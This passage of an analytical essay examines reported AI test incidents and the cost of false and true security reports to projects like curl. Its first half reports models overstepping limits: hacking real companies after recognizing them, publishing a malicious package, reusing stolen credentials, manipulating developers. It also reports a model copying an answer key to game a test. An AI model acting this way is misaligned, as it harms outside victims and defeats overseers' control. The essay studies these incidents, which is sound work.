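Here the way out really was an open connection. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, the machines were online. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. The three models involved behaved differently:

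- **Claude Opus 4.7** was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognized that the target was real, but it didn't stop.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get further in. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then talked itself into believing that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks said 2026.
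- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise and stopped.

Anthropic writes that when models recognized a real system, they continued because they assumed it was part of the challenge. Its description of the four Opus 4.7 runs supports this explanation for only two of them.

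Insurance Journal (2026) later reported a Meta case under the headline "Meta AI Model Accessed Internet, Hacked Outside Firm". The headline is enough to place the case among those with an outside victim, but it doesn't show whether the model exploited a flaw, found an open connection or ignored an instruction.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did much less and didn't hack anyone. The security firm Frontier Security was testing the model's defensive skills in a sandbox built with software from the UK AI Security Institute, and had mistakenly left outgoing internet access open. According to The Next Web (2026), Kimi went online, downloaded the answer key from GitHub and read the solution.

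Frontier Security disclosed the incident, and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*, Asharq Al-Awsat's version of the Reuters story, says that Kimi "bypassed" the sandbox. The connection was open, so "bypassed" misleadingly suggests a barrier. Frontier Security was also worried about who might use the model next, since anyone can download Kimi and run it without Moonshot's supervision.

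### Three questions about each escape

A single label such as "sandbox escape" hides most of the differences between these incidents. The table treats three questions separately and also lists who was affected. Its second column covers only the barrier around the test and leaves out the victims' own weaknesses.

| Incident | Software vulnerability in the barrier? | Environment configured as intended? | Did the model exceed its instructions? | Outsiders affected |
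|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 2024 | None reported | No; broken exercise and exposed service | Unclear; it took an unplanned route, but the card mentions no rule against it | None |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Probably; Anthropic describes an exploit but doesn't identify the flaw | Apparently | Not by escaping or sending the email; yes by publishing the exploit | None reported |
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Yes, in Artifactory | Network largely yes; some tasks were unintentionally impossible | Yes | Hugging Face and users of other services |
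| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | No; internet open | No stated limit, but it continued after recognizing a real company | One company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No | No; internet open | No stated limit, but it dismissed its own correct warning | 15 systems, including a security company's |
| Anthropic's research model | No | No; internet open | No stated limit; it stopped, but only after a break-in | One company |
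| Meta's model | Not clear from the headline | Not clear from the headline | Not clear from the headline | One company |
| Kimi K3 | No | No; internet open | It copied the answer instead of solving the task | None |

Whether an escape exploited a flaw, whether someone requested it, and how much damage it did can vary independently. Mythos Preview defeated a working barrier because a tester asked it to, while Opus 4.7 needed no flaw to get out and did far more damage. Asking only whether there was a real vulnerability is therefore a poor way to assess these cases, because it would rank the requested escape above the theft of a company's data.

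### A faulty test or a model's conduct?

Anthropic considers its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and test.) This view has considerable support. In five of the eight rows, someone had left open a connection or service that should have been closed. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had specified which systems were off limits. The models were also running without the usual protections. OpenAI found in early experiments that its research setup made attacks on infrastructure over 100 times more likely than the setup and instructions its customers get.

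A properly configured, up-to-date sandbox can still contain a model. In an external test, Mythos Preview failed to find any new way out of one.

This explanation fits the Hugging Face attack poorly. OpenAI had closed the known routes before it resumed testing, and the agents found another almost at once. A false belief about the internet partly excuses Claude, because Anthropic gave its models wrong information about where they were, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI's agents. They had a correct and clear rule about which vulnerability to use, and they would have broken it even if Hugging Face had been a simulation.

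The other reading gives less weight to how the model got out than to what it did next. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that policymakers should ask what a capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and limits that don't fully hold. Anthropic's incidents nearly test this. The same mistake exposed three models to the internet, and only one stopped when it recognized that its target was real. The mistake can't explain that difference, though the tasks also differed, and Anthropic rightly warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases.

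An agent's conduct also matters because many useful agents have constant internet access, and disconnecting them is not a fix if they need that access to do their jobs. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested agents built on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Forkast, the agents created fake online identities and tried to manipulate real developers into approving malicious code.

A model's conduct is hard to judge without knowing its instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also received assignments from other agents, and OpenAI had trained them to cooperate in some settings, so they may have treated those messages as orders. That would help explain why so many joined. Following such orders wouldn't make the attack authorized, and OpenAI itself describes the behavior as "misaligned".

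The two readings call for different fixes, and OpenAI is making both by tightening network controls around its tests and changing how it trains and monitors its models. A developer that fixed only the network would be relying on never misconfiguring a test again, while one that changed only training and monitoring would be trusting models whose behavior it is still trying to measure.

The cases with outside victims were not false alarms under either reading, because an intruder had already obtained credentials or data at Hugging Face and the companies that Claude attacked. A vulnerability report, by contrast, can be wrong about what an attacker could do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, as quoted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Intent affects blame and perhaps liability,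 but Hugging Face still had to replace its credentials.

It also matters whether the affected organizations knew about the break-ins. Anthropic reached two of the three that Claude had broken into, and neither had noticed. If Anthropic had treated the open connection as a setup error and just closed it, the organizations might never have found out.

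## What false alarms and wrong dismissals cost

A vendor that investigated every report in depth would rarely miss a real flaw, but its engineers would have little time left to fix any. During triage, a vendor may pursue a report that describes no flaw (a false alarm) or close one that describes a real flaw (a wrong dismissal). A triage team that simply becomes stricter pursues fewer false alarms but dismisses more real flaws.

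### Why careful triage still passes false alarms

Suppose, for illustration, that a vendor receives 200 reports, of which 10 (5%) describe real flaws. The triage team passes 90% of the valid reports to engineers, along with 10% of the other 190. The engineers get 9 real flaws and 19 false alarms, so only 32% of the reports they see are valid, even though the triage team judges nine out of ten reports correctly. The triage team also dismisses one real flaw.

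If 15% of the reports were valid, the same team would pass 27 real flaws and 17 false alarms. The share of passed reports that were real would rise to 61%, even though the team's accuracy had not improved. The team would also dismiss three real flaws instead of one, because there would be more real flaws to miss.

The vendor could also reach 61% by being stricter with the original reports. Suppose the team passed only 60% of the valid reports and 2% of the others:

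| | Real flaws passed | False alarms passed | Share that is real | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% valid | 9 | 19 | 32% | 1 |
| 15% valid | 27 | 17 | 61% | 3 |
| 5% valid, stricter triage | 6 | 3.8 on average | 61% | 4 |

Engineers would see the same proportion of real flaws in the last two rows, but in the last row the vendor has dismissed four of the ten real flaws. A vendor that looks only at the reports that reach its engineers can't tell the two cases apart.

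How strict to be depends on what is at stake. An investigation is worth starting when

**chance that the report is valid × loss avoided if it is > cost of looking**

Investigating a report may prevent only part of the harm the flaw could do, since another researcher might report the same flaw next week. If investigating takes 12 hours and the chance that the flaw is real is 5%, the vendor should investigate only if catching a real flaw would prevent harm equivalent to more than 240 hours of work. A cosmetic bug wouldn't meet that threshold. Catching a leak between customers might prevent harm equivalent to 10,000 hours, in which case a chance of just over 0.12% would be enough.

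Before an engineer spends the full 12 hours on a report, the vendor can take a few minutes to check its records for any command the model ran. The result changes the odds that the vulnerability is real.

### What reports cost the curl project

Some of the most detailed public figures come from curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates it has about thirty billion installations.

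By July 2025, about 5% of the security reports curl had received that year had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. About 20% were "AI slop", as Stenberg (2025) called it in *Death by a thousand slops*, so most of the invalid reports were not obviously AI-written. Three or four of the seven people on curl's security team worked on each report, and each person spent between 30 minutes and three hours on it.

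That comes to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work per report. At a validity rate of 5%, the team would spend 30 to 240 hours assessing reports for each vulnerability it confirmed. At 15%, roughly the rate in earlier years, it would spend 10 to 80 hours. These totals assume that real and false reports take equally long to assess, which may not be true. Computer Weekly reported Stenberg's complaint that even checking whether a report was true now took longer.

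Some of the team could give curl only about three hours a week, so one bad report could use up a volunteer's whole week.

Stenberg tried several ways to discourage bad reports. According to the Linux news site LWN, he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Public shaming helped a little. Banned users could open new accounts. People submitting chatbot output can also do this to escape HackerOne's penalty for reports closed as not applicable, so the penalty matters most to experienced researchers with a reputation to lose.

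Curl ended its bounty on February 1, 2026. Stenberg had worried the previous summer that this would also drive away some skilled professionals.

### Did AI-written reports become more accurate in 2026?

The curl project returned to HackerOne in March after a short period on GitHub. It still accepted reports there but no longer paid for them, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the share of reports that were confirmed had recovered to 15–16% by April, although almost every report now showed signs of AI use.

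| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | More than 15% |
| 2025 | About two a week in the first half of the year | About 5% |
| March–April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| November 2026, one AI scan | 45 at once | 11% |

By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Its bounty had taken from 2019 to July 2025 to find the same number.

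It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from ending the payments, because AI models were also getting better at the same time. Stenberg informally asked other projects whether they saw the same trend, and people from more than two dozen projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, said yes. This suggests that the improvement came more from better tools than from anything curl did.

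Programs that pay for reports had a worse year. Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, described a rise in "higher quality" AI-assisted reports and warned against dismissing them outright. But in October Google found that the "vast majority" of automated submissions to its open-source bounty were invalid, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*.

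Money may explain some of this contrast, since a person who can generate reports for almost nothing needs only an occasional award to profit, but it can't be the whole explanation. In 2025 Mozilla rejected only five or six Firefox reports a month as invalid, less than 10% of the total, according to *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties*. That figure isn't directly comparable with curl's, because a program may not count a report as invalid if it describes an ordinary bug rather than a confirmed vulnerability.

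### A wrong label on a real bug

The last row of the curl table shows how much the definition matters. On November 5, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that looks for vulnerabilities in important open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, gives the maintainers' first verdicts:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
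- 36 were ordinary bugs with no real effect on security.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was backward. The scanner recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) correctly identified bugs, but 40 (89%) were false alarms as vulnerability reports. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". People who find a real shell in a chatbot's sandbox and announce an escape make much the same mistake.

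Curl had also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. That alone could lower the share of reports it judged valid, so the 11% isn't strictly comparable with the spring's 15–16%.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observed in *From Reviewers’ Lens* that little work had been done to help bug hunters understand why reviewers ruled AI-generated reports invalid.

### Too many true reports

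Handling security reports remained hard work for curl's maintainers even as the reports improved. On one Thursday in May, the project received 18 reports in 24 hours, a number that had taken two months to reach two years earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. By late May it was averaging more than one a day. For a true report, maintainers have to write a patch, find the version that introduced the flaw, and publish an advisory, whereas they can close a false one and forget it. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, wrote that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his working hours.

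Many reports were also duplicates. People who use similar AI tools on the same code tend to find the same flaws, and someone has to read each long report closely enough to recognize a duplicate. In April, Jeremy Stanley, an open-source maintainer, asked on a mailing list whether it still made sense to handle AI-found flaws under embargo, keeping them secret while developers prepare a fix. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at Red Hat, replied that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws before the embargo had ended.

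If several honest researchers can find a flaw within days, an attacker probably can too. Later in the thread Dahlman had joined, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that developers should therefore treat such flaws as already public and fix them in the open, which is faster. Dahlman disagreed, arguing that a flaw a small model finds on a home computer is easy to rediscover, but one that took tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing may not be. Dahlman also thought that dropping embargoes would interrupt developers more often without giving them more time to write fixes.

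Both points seem right, which suggests that whether to report a flaw publicly or privately should depend on how easy it was to find and how much harm it could do. Curl decides by severity. Since October 26, it has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub and only high and critical ones privately. Outsiders can now help assess the public reports and check fixes, but attackers also have slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. Stenberg acknowledges this drawback but sees no way to avoid it.

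Duplicates also make a single wrong dismissal less serious, because a vendor that wrongly closes one of five reports of the same flaw still has four chances to get it right. But five reports suggest that attackers may find the flaw soon, so closing all of them would be more dangerous than closing a report of an obscure flaw.

### Programs that paused or changed their rules

| Program | Change in 2026 |
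|---|---|
| curl | Ended its bounty in February; accepted no vulnerability reports in July; moved lesser flaws into public view in October |
| Google's open-source bounty | Demanded stronger proof in March; suspended on October 1 until 2027 |
| Internet Bug Bounty | Paused new submissions on March 27 |
| Node.js | Paused its bounty because the Internet Bug Bounty had paid for it |
| Nextcloud | Paused its bounty in April |
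| GitHub | Split its bounty into public and private programs, as reported in July |

Not all of these programs were reacting to false reports. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, blamed low-quality reports. But HackerOne, which runs the Internet Bug Bounty for widely used open-source software, said AI was speeding up discovery and pointed to the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* shows that one program's pause can lead to another's. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, links GitHub's change to the volume of AI reports.

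In March, Google's open-source program began to require stronger proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Just over six months later, Google suspended the program, though it still accepts reports about attacks on its software supply chain. The stronger requirement evidently didn't reduce the number of reports enough.

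Google also changed its rewards for Chrome and Android. SecurityWeek reported that Google expected some individual awards to fall but its total payments to exceed 2025's record $17.1 million. So although Google closed a program that attracted too many bad reports, it was still willing to pay for good ones.

Bounty platforms have turned to AI to sort reports. HackenProof triages 70% of its submissions without a human and wants to reach 85% by the end of 2026, according to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). The 70% figure doesn't show how many reports of real flaws the system closes by mistake. Mozilla said in 2025 that it avoided AI filters for Firefox because they might reject a legitimate report. Bachmeyer raised the same objection on the mailing list and added that the filter might be the same model that wrote the false report. Automation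 is easier to defend if the software runs the attack, since a successful run doesn't depend on the model's classification of the report.

### Reports about AI products

Nearly all of these figures concern AI-written reports about ordinary software, so they are weak evidence about reports of flaws in AI products, which people may write with or without AI. Google, for example, directs reports of flaws closely linked to its AI products away from the suspended program to a separate bounty, which the suspension didn't affect. OpenAI is a Bugcrowd customer, but Bugcrowd's March figure covers the whole platform.

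No one seems to have published the share of security reports about AI products that turn out to be valid. It could be lower than curl's, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and many don't know what a sandbox normally contains. Famous cases can't be used to estimate the rate, because people remember them for being unusual.

The effort needed to check a report also differs. Anyone can check a claim about curl against its public source code, and AI tools now often supply a working test with the report. Stenberg says producing such a test used to be complicated but is now "just a prompt or two". An honest reporter can therefore easily provide proof when asked.

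The same demand for reproduction can fail badly for a chatbot. Someone who once saw what looked like another person's medical record may never be able to produce it again, and only the vendor can compare the text with its own logs. If the vendor strictly required reproduction, it would dismiss reports of real leaks along with reports of records the chatbot invented. The vendor should therefore require a working demonstration for a claimed sandbox escape, but search its own records when someone reports a possible leak between users, since the search may take very little effort.

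### What a wrong dismissal costs

The most direct effect of a wrong dismissal is a delayed fix. Until the flaw is fixed, anyone else who finds it can use it. The gap in AWS's sandbox stayed open for months this way. Vendors can also lose control of when a flaw becomes public, as Anthropic did when a researcher published the Claude Files API attack after the report was quickly closed, and as OpenAI did with Codex.

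A third harm is that researchers may stop reporting. Someone who spends a week on a careful report and gets a form reply may sell the next finding, publish it immediately or keep quiet. The flood of reports makes this more likely because careful researchers now face the same filters as everyone else. Bachmeyer wrote that many projects send AI-generated submissions "straight to the bit bucket" and that most maintainers have probably stopped telling the senders. A researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether anyone has read the report.

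The effect is hard to measure because unsent reports leave no record. Curl received more good reports after it stopped paying for them, so ending the bounty didn't stop people from reporting. But the increase doesn't show whether the same people were reporting or whether AI users had replaced some experts who left.

Curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, though they continued to support paying customers. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and caught up on other work, and no emergency required a CVE number. When curl began accepting reports again, the feared backlog didn't arrive. The project received seven reports in the first week, one of which was a minor vulnerability.

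That looks like a month of wrong dismissals that did almost no harm, but Stenberg said it was too early to know whether attackers had gained from it. A later report described a high-severity flaw. Curl had given that rating to only two published vulnerabilities since 2021, and the maintainers moved a release up by a few weeks, to October 14, because of the report. The release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities. If the report had arrived at the start of July, the pause could have left it unread for a month.

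A pause is reasonable for a small project whose maintainers are nearly exhausted and whose flaws are mostly minor. It would be much harder to justify for a company that holds other people's conversations and files and can afford to hire more staff.

### Why the error rates are unknown

Vendors can easily count false alarms, because an engineer eventually discovers that there is nothing to fix. They learn about wrong dismissals only if the researcher persists, someone else reports the flaw, or an attacker uses it. A vendor could have a second reviewer recheck a random sample of closed reports to look for wrong dismissals, but the sample would need to be large. In the example with 5% valid reports, the triage team closes 172 reports, including one that is real. A reviewer who rechecked 50 of them would have only a 29% chance of even seeing it.

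A better test would be to mix reports of known flaws into the queue and count how many the triage team closes. The vendor could choose realistic examples, including badly written ones, and wouldn't have to wait for rare errors to turn up.

Alarm fatigue could raise the rate of wrong dismissals over time, because people who deal with false alarms all day may become slower or less careful when a true one arrives. Curl's maintainers have described their exhaustion in detail, and Stenberg wrote about the "mental toll" in both the year of bad reports and the year of good ones. A tired reviewer might dismiss more reports of real flaws, or might accept more doubtful ones to avoid an argument. The curl figures and the maintainers' accounts of stress can't show whether either happened.

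Security professionals often worry that each viral false story of an escaped AI makes the public less likely to believe the next story, but no one appears to have measured this. A researcher would have to compare how vendors, journalists and customers respond to true reports with and without a widely shared false claim beforehand. Simply comparing response times wouldn't work, because true reports differ too much in seriousness.

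False alarms also do harm that is easier to see. If Anthropic was right that the Amazon report on Fable 5 gave attackers nothing new, people lost access to the model for nearly three weeks over a finding that didn't justify it. But even a false alarm can be worth investigating. The mistaken report about leaked ChatGPT transcriptions led OpenAI to a real bug.

The little evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore real reports comes from curl, and it is mildly encouraging. About 95% of the reports its maintainers read in 2025 were wrong, and for much of 2026 they were reading more reports than they could comfortably handle. They still recognized the high-severity flaw when someone reported it, and brought the release forward.
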